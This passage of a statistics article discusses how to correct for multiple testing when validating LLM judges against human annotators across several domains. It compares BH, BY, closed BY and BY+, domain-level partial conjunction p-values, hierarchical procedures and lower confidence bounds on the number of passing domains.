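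For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, the condition holds if the statistic for each true null hypothesis has a correlation of zero or more with every other test statistic, as Lei (2026) notes in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* The alt-test is one-sided, and with enough items its t statistic is close to normal, so whether the condition holds depends mostly on the signs of the correlations.

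Calderon and colleagues recommend BY because the comparisons within a domain depend on one another, but they don't say in which direction. For yes-or-no labels and three annotators who label everything, the direction can be worked out. Let u again be the share of items on which the judge contradicts a unanimous panel and so loses to all three annotators. Since it beats an annotator only when that annotator alone dissents, it never beats two on the same item. For annotators j and k with leads L(j) and L(k) over the judge, the covariance between the item-by-item differences is therefore

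u − L(j) × L(k).

Neither lead can be greater than u, because the annotators win only on items where they are unanimous. If the null hypothesis for annotator j is true, L(j) is positive. The product of the two leads is then at most u², so the covariance is at least u − u², which is never negative. The slightly negative correlation found earlier occurred when the judge never contradicted a unanimous panel, and every null hypothesis is false in that case. So in this simple design the leave-one-out comparisons meet BH's condition, at least as far as the normal approximation holds.

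The result does not hold for every design. A judge compared with four annotators might repeat annotator 1's mistakes on 20% of the items and annotator 2's mistakes on a different 20%, while the other annotators are right. On those items, the judge ties with the annotator who made the mistake and loses to the rest. Annotators 1 and 2 each lead it by exactly 0.20, so with a margin of 0.2 both null hypotheses are true, and the correlation between the two comparisons is −0.25. Having three or more possible labels can also produce negative correlations. Correlations should still be positive in most cases, because items that are hard for the judge tend to make it lose to several annotators at once. A researcher who has the labels can estimate the correlations directly, although a small sample won't show whether a weak correlation is positive or negative.

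If the condition fails and the dependence is arbitrary, the bound on BH's FDR for 15 tests at q = 0.05 rises to 0.05 × 3.32, or 16.6%. For normally distributed statistics, the FDR is much lower than that in the cases mathematicians have worked out. Lyu and Wang constructed an example with eight tests in which it is 5.25%. They also showed that if every null hypothesis is true and no correlation is positive, BH makes a false rejection with probability at most 5.15%, whatever the number of tests. Lei found a worse case that requires many tests, with an FDR of at least 8.1%, in which the true null hypotheses are positively correlated with one another and negatively correlated with the false ones. In judge validation, this would require a sample that overstates the judge's performance where it is bad and understates it where it is good.

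These worst cases are a poor guide to a typical study. In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) simulated 10,000 two-sided tests with more ordinary correlations, about 0.1 in size. The average false share stayed within about 1% of its value for independent tests, but its standard deviation rose from 13% to 58% of that value. Comparisons within a domain can be much more strongly correlated (0.81 for the bad judge described earlier), and there are far fewer of them. So even if BH is valid, most tables would have no false wins, and an occasional one would have several.

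### Domains that share items or annotators

If each domain has its own items, sampled separately, pooling the domains adds no new dependence. The p-values for restaurant reviews carry no information about the sampling error for skin lesions. BH on all 15 p-values is then valid as long as its dependence condition holds within each domain.

Using the same annotators in several domains does not by itself make the p-values from those domains dependent. The alt-test treats the annotators as fixed and the items as a sample, so if the same three people label separate items in five domains, the sampling errors are still independent. The true results may well be similar across domains, since a careless annotator is easy to beat in all of them, but that affects which null hypotheses are true, not whether the p-values depend on one another. The researcher still can't treat the five domains as five independent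 groups of people and generalise from them to annotators at large.

The main problem is that comparisons share items. In the study of replies to queer teenagers, all 40 comparisons for a judge depend on one set of replies. Replies that are hard to rate would make the correlations positive, but shared items could also make them negative. Suppose a judge gives nearly every summary top marks for fluency and is too harsh on consistency. A sample that happens to contain many excellent summaries will make the judge look better on fluency and worse on consistency. If the judge is truly unacceptable on one of the two and acceptable on the other, this is the mixture of signs in Lei's construction. BH is therefore harder to justify by assumption when the comparisons are between rated aspects of the same items, and a correction that allows any dependence is worth having.

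### Corrections that improve on BY

BY allows any dependence, but it is less powerful than it needs to be. *Bringing closure to FDR control (2025)* introduced closed BY, which rejects everything BY rejects and sometimes more. A later paper, *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control (2025)*, proves that closed BY keeps the FDR guarantee under any dependence, so there is no longer a statistical reason to prefer the original.

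A closely related procedure, BY+, comes from *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control (2025)*. It considers every set S of hypotheses that might be the true null hypotheses. For a set with s members, let h = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/s. Each p-value in S that is at most q/h scores

1 / ⌈s × h × p / q⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, and larger p-values score 0. The researcher may reject a group R of hypotheses if, for every S, the share of R that belongs to S is no larger than the total score of S. One of these sets really is the set of true null hypotheses. For that set, the share is the proportion of false wins, and the expected score is at most q by the same argument about slots that justified BY. The FDR is therefore at most q.

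In the example table, BY+ allows eight rejections, two more than BY. The extra wins are 0.009 in C and 0.012 in D. C now has two wins and passes, so the report lists three passing domains instead of two. A ninth rejection would have to include a p-value of 0.02 or more, which is not allowed. Suppose S consists of 0.02 and the six p-values from 0.03 to 0.045 and from 0.2 to 0.6 that BY+ has not rejected. With seven members, h is 2.59 and the limit q/h is 0.0193. Every p-value in S is above that limit, so none of them scores, yet S would contain one of the nine rejections.

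Nguyen and Fithian propose another procedure, IndBH, for researchers who know which tests are independent. They prove that a procedure keeps the FDR below q if it meets three conditions. Every rejected p-value must satisfy the BH inequality for the final number of rejections, lowering a p-value must never remove a rejection, and the decision on a hypothesis must not depend on the other p-values in its own group of dependent tests. Domains with separate items form such groups.

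One simple rule that meets the conditions tests each comparison together with only the smallest p-value from every other domain, keeping the BH thresholds for 15 tests. For 0.009 in C, the p-values from the other domains are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.012 and 0.045. With 0.009 included, the fourth smallest of the five is 0.012, which is below its threshold of 0.0133, so 0.009 is a win. Applied to the whole table, the rule gives the same eight wins as BY+, and the judge passes in A, B and C. The rule allows any dependence within a domain but requires the domains to be independent of one another, so it can't be used when the domains are different aspects of the same items.

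Researchers in other fields have mostly ignored the problem. Nguyen and Fithian report that people in genomics rarely use BY, partly because they believe it loses too much power, and that simulations with realistic correlations usually support that choice. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing (2026)* also describes BY as often overly conservative. When each domain has its own items, BH seems a reasonable choice if the estimated correlations are positive. If the domains share items, or the researcher would rather not defend an assumption about the signs of the correlations, BY+ is the better default. In the example, BH gives four domains, BY+ gives three and BY gives two.

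### What judge studies have corrected so far

Studies that use the alt-test have generally followed the original paper in choosing BY, as BenGER did. *STATe-of-Thoughts* did too, and it shows how strict BY can be on a large family of small tests. It had 288 annotators with ten items each, and adding annotators instead of items made a rejection almost impossible. BY's divisor for 288 tests is 6.24, so a p-value can count as a win on its own only if it is at most 0.000028. Larger p-values can still count if there are enough of them, because the threshold for the i-th smallest is i times as high. With ten items, however, the smallest p-value a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test can produce is 1/1,024, or about 0.001, so at least 36 annotators would have to reach that minimum for BY to reject any hypothesis.

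Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, used BH when comparing two systems that answer legal questions at Bloomberg Law, rather than when validating a judge. GPT-4o judged the answers to 117 queries on several measures of quality. The researchers considered Bonferroni, Holm and BH, and chose BH because the study was exploratory and covered many aspects of performance. Their correction limits false claims that one system is better than the other. They selected the judge by comparing its agreement with human raters on several coefficients, and the correction doesn't protect against a bad choice at that step.

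BH's estimate of the false share is useful even for studies that made no joint correction. On average, chance would produce at most about ten of the 71 passes that Omar and colleagues found, so the estimated false share is up to 10/71, or 14%. A reader who accepts an FDR of 15% can keep all 71 passes, but an FDR of 5% would require a stricter cut-off that might exclude some of them. Identifying which ones would require the individual p-values.

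## The case for correcting domains instead of single comparisons

The pooled correction limits the share of the judge's wins that are false. But when a paper reports "the judge passes in X out of 5 domains", its readers will want to know what share of those passes are false, and that share can be very different.

Suppose the judge has 12 wins, 11 of them real, and passes in four domains. One win in 12, or about 8%, is false. If the false win is one of only two wins in its domain, the judge should have failed there, so one pass in four (25%) is false. If that domain also has two real wins, all four passes are correct. Both outcomes contribute equally to the FDR for comparisons.

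### How a false win becomes a false pass

With three annotators, a pass is false if the judge is truly good enough for fewer than two of them. In one uncorrected domain, a judge that is not good enough for any of them has about a 0.7% chance of passing if the tests are independent. The chance is 5% if the tests are perfectly correlated, because a false win on one test then means a false win on all three. The chance is 9.75% if the judge is instead good enough for one annotator, that annotator's test detects this, and the other two tests are independent.

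Pooled BH can leave a judge with one real win per domain almost unchecked. Take 20 domains with three annotators each. In every domain the judge is good enough for one annotator, with a tiny p-value to prove it, and unacceptable against the other two. It deserves to pass nowhere. Since 40 of the 60 null hypotheses are true, BH holds the FDR to 40 × 0.05/60, or 3.3%. But the 20 real wins raise the threshold for the next p-value to 21 × 0.05/60 = 0.0175. With 40 independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance that at least one p-value falls below that is

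1 − 0.9825⁴⁰ ≈ 0.51.

Any such false win gives its domain a second win, so the domain passes. The researcher therefore reports at least one pass about half the time, and every reported pass is false. The FDR is 3.3% for comparisons and 51% for domains. BY lowers the domain FDR to about 14%, still nearly three times the target.

Judges that fall one win short of a pass are not rare. In Calderon and colleagues' two datasets with four annotators, a pass takes two wins, and the judge beat exactly one annotator in three of the 12 pairings of model and dataset. The example is extreme only in that the judge falls one win short in every domain.

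Statisticians met the same problem in genetics and brain imaging, where researchers test single locations and then report whole genes or regions. Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Testing hypotheses on a tree*, point out that an FDR guarantee for single hypotheses does not extend to groups that researchers form from them afterwards. They simulated 10,000 hypotheses in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, with the real effects concentrated in a few blocks and along part of the diagonal. Pooled BH kept the FDR for single hypotheses below its target of 20%, but the FDR for rows far exceeded 20%. One false rejection was enough to select a row with no real effects. The two-out-of-three rule is stricter, so pooled BH should inflate the FDR for domains less than it did for rows, except in domains where the judge already has one real win.

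The choice of level can greatly change real results. Bogomolov and colleagues also looked for genetic variants that affect a gene's activity in at least one of 44 human tissues. Pooled BH selected about 86,000 variants, while a method that controls the FDR for variants selected about 45,000. Nobody knows how many of the other 41,000 are false, and pooled BH gives no guarantee about them.

### One p-value for each domain

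A researcher who wants to make claims about domains can compute one p-value for each domain and correct those. Benjamini and Heller worked out how to do this in 2008. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (Bogomolov, 2021) explains that their problem came from brain imaging, where they wanted to find the locations that are active in at least u of n mental tasks. For a judge with m annotators in a domain, the null hypothesis is that the judge is good enough for fewer than u of them. This is a partial conjunction hypothesis, and its p-value is a partial conjunction p-value. If u = 1, the claim being tested is that the judge is good enough for at least one annotator, and if u = m, that it is good enough for all of them.

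Benjamini and Heller's method, as summarised in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015), ignores the u − 1 smallest p-values and tests whether the remaining ones contain any real win. The null hypothesis allows up to u − 1 real wins, and the smallest p-values may belong to those. Evidence of a real win among the rest is therefore evidence of at least u real wins.

The simplest version uses the Bonferroni correction. If p(u) is the u-th smallest p-value in the domain, the domain's p-value is

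(m − u + 1) × p(u).

With three annotators and u = 2, this is twice the second smallest p-value. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, where the judge is truly good enough for only one annotator. The second smallest p-value can then be at most t only if at least one of the two true null hypotheses has a p-value of at most t. The chance of that is at most 2t, however the tests depend on each other. If the judge is unacceptable against all three annotators, at least two of the three p-values must be at most t. The expected number that small is at most 3t, so the chance of getting two or more is at most 1.5t.

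The researcher then runs BH or BY on the domain p-values. For the example table, with u = 2, this gives:

| Domain | Second smallest p-value | Domain p-value | BH threshold | BY threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | 0.01 | 0.0044 |
| B | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.0088 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.03 | 0.0131 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.0175 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.0219 |

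The judge passes in A, B and C under BH, and in A and B under BY. Pooled BH also passed it in D because it had many wins in other domains. When the correction is applied to domains, results elsewhere cannot make D pass, because D's p-value is 0.07 and no BH threshold is above 0.05. D would need a second p-value of 0.025 or less to pass at even the most lenient threshold.

A researcher could also require the judge to beat all three annotators. With u = 3, the domain p-value is the largest of the three, and domains A, B and C still pass BH, although the p-values for B and C exactly equal their thresholds of 0.02 and 0.03. The researcher has to choose u before seeing the results, because trying several values and reporting the best one is also repeated testing.

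The usual passing rule, a winning rate of at least one half, sets u to half the number of annotators, rounded up. Domains with different numbers of annotators can have different values of u, which Bogomolov's results allow.

### Choosing how to combine the p-values

The Bonferroni version is too strict when a domain has many annotators. KiloGram, a dataset of tangram descriptions, has 50 crowdworkers, so the judge needs 25 wins to pass and the domain p-value is 26 × p(25). If all 50 p-values were 0.01, the domain p-value would be 0.26 and the judge would fail, despite strong evidence of a win against every annotator.

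Simes' method avoids this by adjusting each remaining p-value for its rank, much as BH does, and would give 0.01 for the same domain. With three annotators and u = 2, it takes the smaller of 2 × p(2) and p(3). The five domain p-values in the example stay the same, but a domain with three p-values of 0.04 would go from 0.08 to 0.04. Simes' method requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent, which holds approximately for yes-or-no labels from three annotators but not for every design.

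Fisher's method multiplies the remaining p-values, so several moderately small ones can add up to strong evidence. It requires independent tests, which rules it out for comparisons that share items and reference annotators. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 tests in which every null hypothesis was true. One third of the tests were independent, one third had correlations of 0.2 with one another, and one third had correlations of 0.5. At the 5% level, Fisher's method wrongly detected an effect in 23.4% of the runs, compared with 4.6% for Bonferroni.

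All of these p-values are conservative when the judge has no real win against any annotator. If all three null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, twice the second smallest of the three p-values is at most 0.05 only about 0.2% of the time. The method is this strict because it must also limit false passes when the judge has one real win, and the researcher can't tell which case applies. Wang and Owen prove that more powerful tests always exist, but those tests are not monotone, which means that a smaller p-value for one annotator can turn a pass into a fail, a result few readers would accept.

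### What the domain-level guarantee covers

If the domain p-values are valid and the domains are independent, running BH on those p-values keeps the expected share of false passes among all passes at or below q. Bogomolov shows that this holds under any dependence within a domain, as long as the method of combining p-values allows for that dependence, which the Bonferroni version always does. A researcher no longer has to worry that comparisons with four annotators might be negatively correlated. In the 20 domains where the judge has one real win each, BH on the domain p-values keeps the chance of any false pass at 5% or less, instead of 51%.

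When domains share items, BH with the Bonferroni version still controls the FDR if the p-value for each true null hypothesis is positively dependent on the p-values in the other domains. With Simes' version, all the comparisons have to be positively dependent. The Simes result needed a separate proof because combining p-values can destroy the kind of positive dependence that the standard proof for BH requires. Bogomolov credits Abba Krieger with showing this and proves that BH still controls the FDR.

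If a judge is too generous on fluency and too harsh on consistency, both forms of positive dependence may fail, and the researcher should use BY across the domains. BY reduces q less here than in the pooled family because there are fewer p-values. For five domains, it divides q by 2.28 instead of 3.32. For the ten aspects of emotional support, with four annotators each, it divides q by 2.93 instead of 4.28.

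Correcting domains also limits how much a researcher can gain by adding easy domains to a study. Adding 19 easy domains to a hard one raises the hard domain's threshold to 0.05, so its chance of a false pass is at most 5%. Under pooled BH, that chance is almost 10% if the judge has one real win in the hard domain. Removing difficult domains still helps the researcher. If E is dropped from the example, BY's threshold for the third domain rises from 0.0131 to 0.018, which equals C's p-value, so C passes and "2 of 5" again becomes "3 of 4".

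### Hierarchical procedures

A domain p-value does not show which annotators the judge beat. To find out, a researcher can use a hierarchical procedure, which first selects domains and then tests the comparisons inside the selected ones.

The second stage needs its own correction because the researcher has picked the domains for their small p-values. Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, give an example with 100 families of two true null hypotheses each. A researcher selects every family that has a p-value below 0.05 and applies Bonferroni at 0.05 inside it. About 10% of the families get selected, and on average 50.6% of those contain a false rejection. Across all 100 families the rate is about 5%, but all the errors are in the selected families.

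Their remedy is to use a stricter level in the second stage. If the researcher selects R of D domains, each selected domain gets the level

R × q / D.

In the example table, BH on the domain p-values selects A, B and C, so the level inside each is 3 × 0.05/5 = 0.03. BH at that level has thresholds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the judge beats all three annotators in all three domains. When the second stage uses BH, a selected domain always keeps at least two wins, because its second smallest p-value is at most half of the level inside the domain and BH's second threshold is two thirds of that level.

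The guarantee is that the share of false wins, averaged over the selected domains, is at most 5% in expectation. Each domain counts equally, however many wins it has. Benjamini and Bogomolov show that this average can differ greatly from the pooled rate. In their example, 20 families (here, domains) have one true and one false discovery (here, win) each, and another 20 have 18 true discoveries each. Of the 400 discoveries, 20 are false, which is 5%, but the average over the families is 25%. The reverse can also happen, with an average of 5% and a pooled rate of 26%, so controlling one rate does not control the other.

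A hospital that would be harmed by any false win can use Holm instead of BH in the second stage. The expected share of selected domains that contain even one false win is then at most 5%. At level 0.03, Holm also finds all nine wins in A, B and C, while pooled BY found only six in the whole table. The two-stage method finds more wins in the same data partly because it does not test individual comparisons in D and E, and partly because it assumes that the domains are independent.

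Studies with more than two levels, such as annotators within subjects within languages, can arrange their hypotheses in a tree. Yekutieli proposed FDR methods for such trees in 2008. Bogomolov and colleagues describe three error rates he discussed: the FDR over all discoveries in the tree, over the discoveries at one level, and over only the most detailed discoveries in each branch. They note that his methods rely on very strong independence assumptions.

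TreeBH runs BH at the top level and moves down only from the hypotheses it rejects, using a stricter significance level where it rejected few of the hypotheses above. At each level of the tree, it limits a weighted average, across the families tested, of the share of discoveries that are false. TreeBH requires certain kinds of positive dependence, though a more conservative version allows any dependence. A related method, the p-filter, controls the FDR at several levels at once and keeps the results consistent between them. The p-filter doesn't average over families, so many real wins in other domains can offset a false win in a small one.

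In its usual form, TreeBH tests the null hypothesis that the judge beats none of a domain's annotators, so rejecting it shows that the judge beats at least one, but not necessarily that the domain passes. Simes' method with u = 1 gives D a p-value of 0.036, below its threshold of 0.04, so TreeBH selects D along with A, B and C, but then finds only one win in D. The researcher can claim that the judge beats at least one annotator in D, but needs the p-value for u = 2 to claim that D passes.

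### An audit with nine uncorrected domains

In practice, researchers often skip correction at the domain level. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots give different advice depending on the user's name. They sent identical requests in nine domains, such as employment, health and travel, under Chilean names associated with high or low social status. They compared groups of users rather than a judge with an annotator, but they also ran several tests in each domain and then claimed that certain domains stood out.

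Employment stood out most. With high-status names, GPT-4o mini gave job advice in a more positive tone (a difference of 0.48 standard deviations, p < 0.001), and an LLM judge rated the advice as more helpful (0.26, p < 0.05). Abeliuk and colleagues applied BH to the individual words that differed within each comparison, but did not correct jointly across domains, models and measures. They acknowledge this, treat the patterns across domains as descriptive, and recommend hierarchical FDR control for future studies, citing Yekutieli.

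The correction would probably have changed some results but not others. Twelve measures in nine domains give up to 108 tests per model, not counting the tests on words. Chance alone would produce about five results with p < 0.05 but only about 0.1 with p < 0.001. The difference in tone is therefore unlikely to be luck, at least for this model, but the difference in helpfulness could easily be. A hierarchical analysis would have computed one p-value per domain, used those to select domains, and only then tested which measures differed in employment.

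### What speaks for the pooled method

Pooling is easier to carry out because the researcher sorts one list of p-values, runs a standard function and counts the rejections, without choosing u, a way of combining p-values or a second-stage level. It also identifies the annotators the judge beat. Two-stage methods can do this too, but they are harder to explain. Knowing which annotators the judge beat is useful when they are not interchangeable, since a judge that beats two junior annotators and loses to the senior one may not be a good replacement for the panel.

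The domain-level objection also matters less when the judge is good enough for all the annotators in some domains and for none in the others, because false wins then rarely decide whether a domain passes. In the example, the pooled and domain-level versions of BY pass the same two domains, and the two versions of BH differ only on domain D.

The better defence of correcting single comparisons is that some papers report them. Calderon and colleagues introduce the correction to keep the winning rate from overstating how many annotators the judge beats. Pooled BH protects a claim such as "the judge beat 11 of 15 annotators", provided its dependence condition holds. But if the researcher turns winning rates into passes and counts those, a single false win can change the verdict on a whole domain.

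## The case for a confidence bound on the number of domains

BH on the domain p-values passes the judge in domains A, B and C. A reader may well take "the judge passes in 3 of 5 domains" to mean that at least three of the passes are true. An FDR correction doesn't support that reading, because it limits the average share of false passes but gives no lower bound on the number of true ones.

Dror and colleagues designed a method for comparing two language-processing algorithms across many datasets. It gives a lower bound on the number of datasets where one algorithm is better, and it lists specific datasets where the data support that conclusion. The bound exceeds the true number at most 5% of the time, and the chance that the list includes any dataset where the algorithm isn't better is also at most 5%. The bound can be larger than the length of the list because the data may show that the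 algorithm is better on some dataset without showing which one. The method also applies to LLM judges if we replace datasets with domains.

### Why a corrected count can be too high or too low

Suppose a researcher has 100 domains, and each of the five p-values from the example (0.0012, 0.006, 0.018, 0.07 and 0.6) occurs in 20 of them. BH then passes the judge in 60 domains, and at an FDR of 5% about three of those passes may be false. If those three are the only errors, the judge deserves to pass in 57 domains and 60 is too high. But weak tests also miss domains. If the judge also deserves to pass in the 20 domains with p-values of 0.07, the true number is 77 and 60 is too low. The count doesn't show whether there are more false passes or missed domains.

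Even "about three" is only an average. If the share of false discoveries averages 5%, it can reach 50% in as many as one study in ten, and 100% in as many as one in 20. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) uses a different argument to reach the same weak guarantee, that a researcher who knows only that BH rejected a set of hypotheses can be 95% confident that at least one of the rejections is correct. The individual p-values often support a stronger claim, but finding it takes a different calculation.

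When tests are correlated, BH occasionally makes many false rejections in a single study. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, took real data on about 65 metabolites and shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, so that every null hypothesis was true. BH made no false rejections in about 96% of the shuffled datasets, which is consistent with its guarantee, but in some of the others it rejected as many as 85% of the hypotheses. Testing a judge on many aspects of the same items could likewise produce many false rejections if the sample happened to favour the judge on most of them.

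Calderon and colleagues write in the alt-test paper that controlling the FDR ensures that the winning rate "does not overestimate the true percentage of wins". This is nearly right in a single domain with three annotators. However the tests depend on one another, BY produces a false win at most 5% of the time if the judge is truly good enough for none of the annotators, 4.5% if it is good enough for one, and 2.7% if it is good enough for two.

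For larger families, the statement "does not overestimate" is true only on average. In the earlier example of 20 domains with one real win each, pooled BH reports more than 20 wins in about half of all studies, and BY does so in 14%. A larger example has 100 domains with three annotators each. The judge is good enough in half of the 300 comparisons, and the tests detect all of those. If the tests are independent, BY's count is too high about 45% of the time. The excess is usually only a win or two out of 150, so the winning rate is still accurate enough for most purposes.

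### Deriving the bound

The previous section used partial conjunction tests within a domain to check whether the judge is good enough for at least u annotators. The same tests also work across domains, with the domain p-values as inputs. The null hypothesis is that the judge should pass in fewer than u of the N domains. The researcher tests u = 1, then u = 2 and so on, and stops at the first test that fails to reject. The last u for which the null was rejected is the lower confidence bound on the number of domains where the judge should pass.

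Testing successive values of u in this way needs no correction for multiple testing. Heller (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, gives a short proof. Suppose the judge deserves to pass in k domains. The bound is too high only if it exceeds k, which requires rejecting the hypothesis that fewer than k + 1 domains deserve a pass. That hypothesis is true, so a valid test at level α rejects it with probability at most α. Rejections at smaller values of u are all correct, and the researcher reaches larger values only after wrongly rejecting this hypothesis.

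Dror and colleagues recommend two ways of computing the p-value for each u. With the domain p-values sorted from p(1) to p(N), the Bonferroni form is

(N − u + 1) × p(u).

It is valid however the domains depend on one another. Fisher's form combines the p-values from p(u) upwards into

X = −2 × [ln p(u) + ... + ln p(N)],

and its p-value is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom is at least X. This requires independent domains. For the five domains in the example, the two forms give:

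| Claim to be tested | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 domain | 0.006 | 0.00004 |
| At least 2 domains | 0.024 | 0.002 |
| At least 3 domains | 0.054 | 0.026 |
| At least 4 domains | 0.14 | 0.18 |

With 95% confidence, the judge deserves to pass in at least two domains, or at least three if the domains are independent. Fisher's form gives the higher bound because it uses D's p-value of 0.07 as well as C's 0.018. If the judge deserved to pass in only two domains, the three largest p-values would rarely be this small together.

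Only the domains need to be independent here, because each domain's p-value allows for any dependence among its annotators. If the domains share items, the researcher should use the Bonferroni form.

Other methods fall between these two. Simes' method is also valid under positive dependence, but in this example it gives two domains, like Bonferroni. *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (Dey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) adds the Cauchy combination method, which transforms the p-values so that their average has a nearly known distribution even when they are dependent. It gives a p-value of 0.044 for u = 3, which supports three domains, but only weakly, because the method is only approximately valid and its proof assumes that each pair of test statistics is normally distributed. P-values already combined from several annotators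 do not satisfy that assumption.

### Naming the domains with Holm

Dror and colleagues use the Holm procedure to identify datasets. With N domains, it compares the smallest p-value with α/N, the next smallest with α/(N − 1), and so on. In the example, A's p-value of 0.0012 is below 0.01 and B's 0.006 is below 0.0125, but C's 0.018 is above 0.0167, so the procedure identifies only A and B.

Holm's guarantee holds under any dependence, and the proof is short. Suppose the judge should not pass in m₀ of the N domains. Before Holm's procedure reaches the first of these, it has tested at most N − m₀ others, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false pass therefore requires at least one of the m₀ p-values to be at most α/m₀, and the probability of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

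Holm's list always contains as many domains as the Bonferroni bound counts, because (N − u + 1) × p(u) is at most α exactly when p(u) meets Holm's threshold. A researcher who uses Bonferroni for the count can therefore also name that many domains. Fisher's bound does not identify which domains pass. The evidence for a third pass comes from C, D and E together, so it does not show that C is the third domain, even though C has the next smallest p-value.

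Some recent judge studies use Holm's correction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applies it to 27 comparisons between a grading model called Jev Choice and several LLM judges. Four differences remain significant, two favoring Jev Choice and two favoring an LLM judge. One of them, Gemini's lead on a dialogue dataset, is not significant under a different test (adjusted p = 0.19). The list of significant differences can thus depend on the choice of test as well as on the correction.

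*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of LLM peer reviewers, applies Holm across three conferences for each model and measure, and treats any surviving result as a sign that the model performs consistently across venues. But a result can survive Holm when the data support a difference at only one conference, as with p-values of 0.001, 0.4 and 0.6. A claim about all three conferences requires the test with u = 3, whose p-value is the largest of the three p-values.

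### Simulations and early applications

To check the method, Dror and colleagues simulated 100 tests in which every null hypothesis was true, so any count above zero was an overestimate. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with independent tests and 1,000 times with the partly correlated tests described in the previous section. The table shows how often each method overestimated.

| Method | Independent tests | Partly correlated tests |
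|---|---|---|
| Counting p-values up to 0.05 | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Bonferroni bound | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Fisher bound | 2.1% | 23.4% |

The figures for independent tests are lower than the exact values of 99.4%, 4.9% and 5.0%. The gaps are too wide to be chance over 1,000 runs, so the simulation probably differed from its description in some way. Both sets of figures show that, for independent tests, simple counting nearly always overestimates when there is nothing to find, and both bounds stay within their stated error rates.

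They then applied the bounds to published comparisons of algorithms. The algorithms are all long out of date, but the results show how differently the methods can behave.

| Comparison | p-values up to 0.05 | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parsers, 7 genres | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Two part-of-speech taggers, 23 languages | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Two sentiment classifiers, 12 set-ups | 10 | 6 | Not valid |

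In the parser comparison, five of the seven p-values lay between 0.08 and 0.17. None is convincing alone, but so many moderately small values are unlikely if the parsers are equally good. Fisher's bound uses this evidence, and simple counting was too cautious without it. For sentiment, simple counting gave too high a number. Each set-up shared its test reviews with two others, so only the Bonferroni bound was appropriate. At α = 0.01, simple counting gave six set-ups and Bonferroni two, again a difference of four.

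Dror and colleagues say that the tagger MIMICK outperformed its rival in the six languages identified by Holm's procedure, but the rival was more accurate in three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The p-values evidently came from a two-sided test, which detects a difference in either direction, so the counts of 11, 6 and 16 are better understood as numbers of languages in which the two taggers differ.

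The alt-test avoids this problem because its p-values are one-sided. A researcher interested in both directions can compute two bounds, as *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews* (2019) proposes for medical trials. One bound is on the number of studies with a positive effect, and the other is on the number with a negative effect. Each uses α/2, so both hold together with 95% confidence. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) develops a similar pair for positive and non-positive effects. This pair would suit a judge because a lower bound on the number of domains where the judge is unacceptable also gives an upper bound on the number where it is acceptable.

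In the example table, the second bound would add nothing, because evidence that the judge is unacceptable would have to come from p-values near 1, and the largest is 0.6. Using α/2 would also lower Fisher's bound from three domains to two, because 0.026 is just above 0.025.

### Large numbers of domains

The main objection to lower bounds is that they can be too cautious to be useful, especially with many domains. Dror and colleagues accept this and describe BH as more appropriate when a researcher can tolerate some errors as long as they are a small share of all claims. They expect researchers to be in this position as the number of datasets grows.

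The 100 domains from earlier, made of 20 copies of the example, show how much is at stake.

| Method | Kind of result | 5 domains | 100 domains | Dependence allowed between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm | Lower bound, with names | 2 | 0 | Any |
| BY | Named passes, FDR at most 5% | 2 | 20 | Any |
| Simes | Lower bound | 2 | 38 | Independent or positive |
| BH | Named passes, FDR at most 5% | 3 | 60 | Independent or positive |
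| Fisher | Lower bound | 3 | 69 | Independent only |

Holm passes no domains because its first threshold is now 0.0005 and the smallest p-value is 0.0012. But 60 of the 100 p-values are 0.018 or less, so a researcher would be foolish to conclude from Holm's result that the judge might deserve no passes. BH is far more useful because it passes 60 domains, of which only about three are likely to be wrong.

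Fisher's bound, however, is higher than BH's count. Twenty p-values of 0.07 are strong evidence together, but BH rejects none of them. Controlling the FDR is therefore better for naming many domains, and Fisher's bound is better for counting them if they are independent. When the domains share items, the researcher must choose between a weak guarantee about the count and a stronger assumption about the dependence.

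A lower bound can be informative even for a study that published only its number of passes. Omar and colleagues found 71 passes in 201 tests at the 0.05 level. If the tests were independent and we set aside 58 passes as real, 13 would remain among 143 tests. Chance alone would produce 13 or more less than 3% of the time, so at least one of them is probably real too, for a total of 59. Setting aside 59 leaves 12 passes in 142 tests. Chance would produce 12 or more 5.3% of the time, so the lower bound is 59. But the tests were not independent, because up to 18 judges labelled the same items in each dataset. This makes 59 too optimistic as a 95% bound, and a valid one would require the individual p-values.

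The bound also depends on what counts as a separate domain. Dror and colleagues consider their method most useful when the datasets come from different languages or subject areas. If several datasets could just as well form one large dataset, "at least eight domains" may be one finding counted eight times.

### Bounds for a set of domains chosen afterwards

Researchers often want a bound for particular domains, which they choose only after seeing the results. The bound for all five domains does not provide this. Goeman and Solari obtain one with closed testing, a technique that other statisticians introduced in 1976 to control the familywise error rate.

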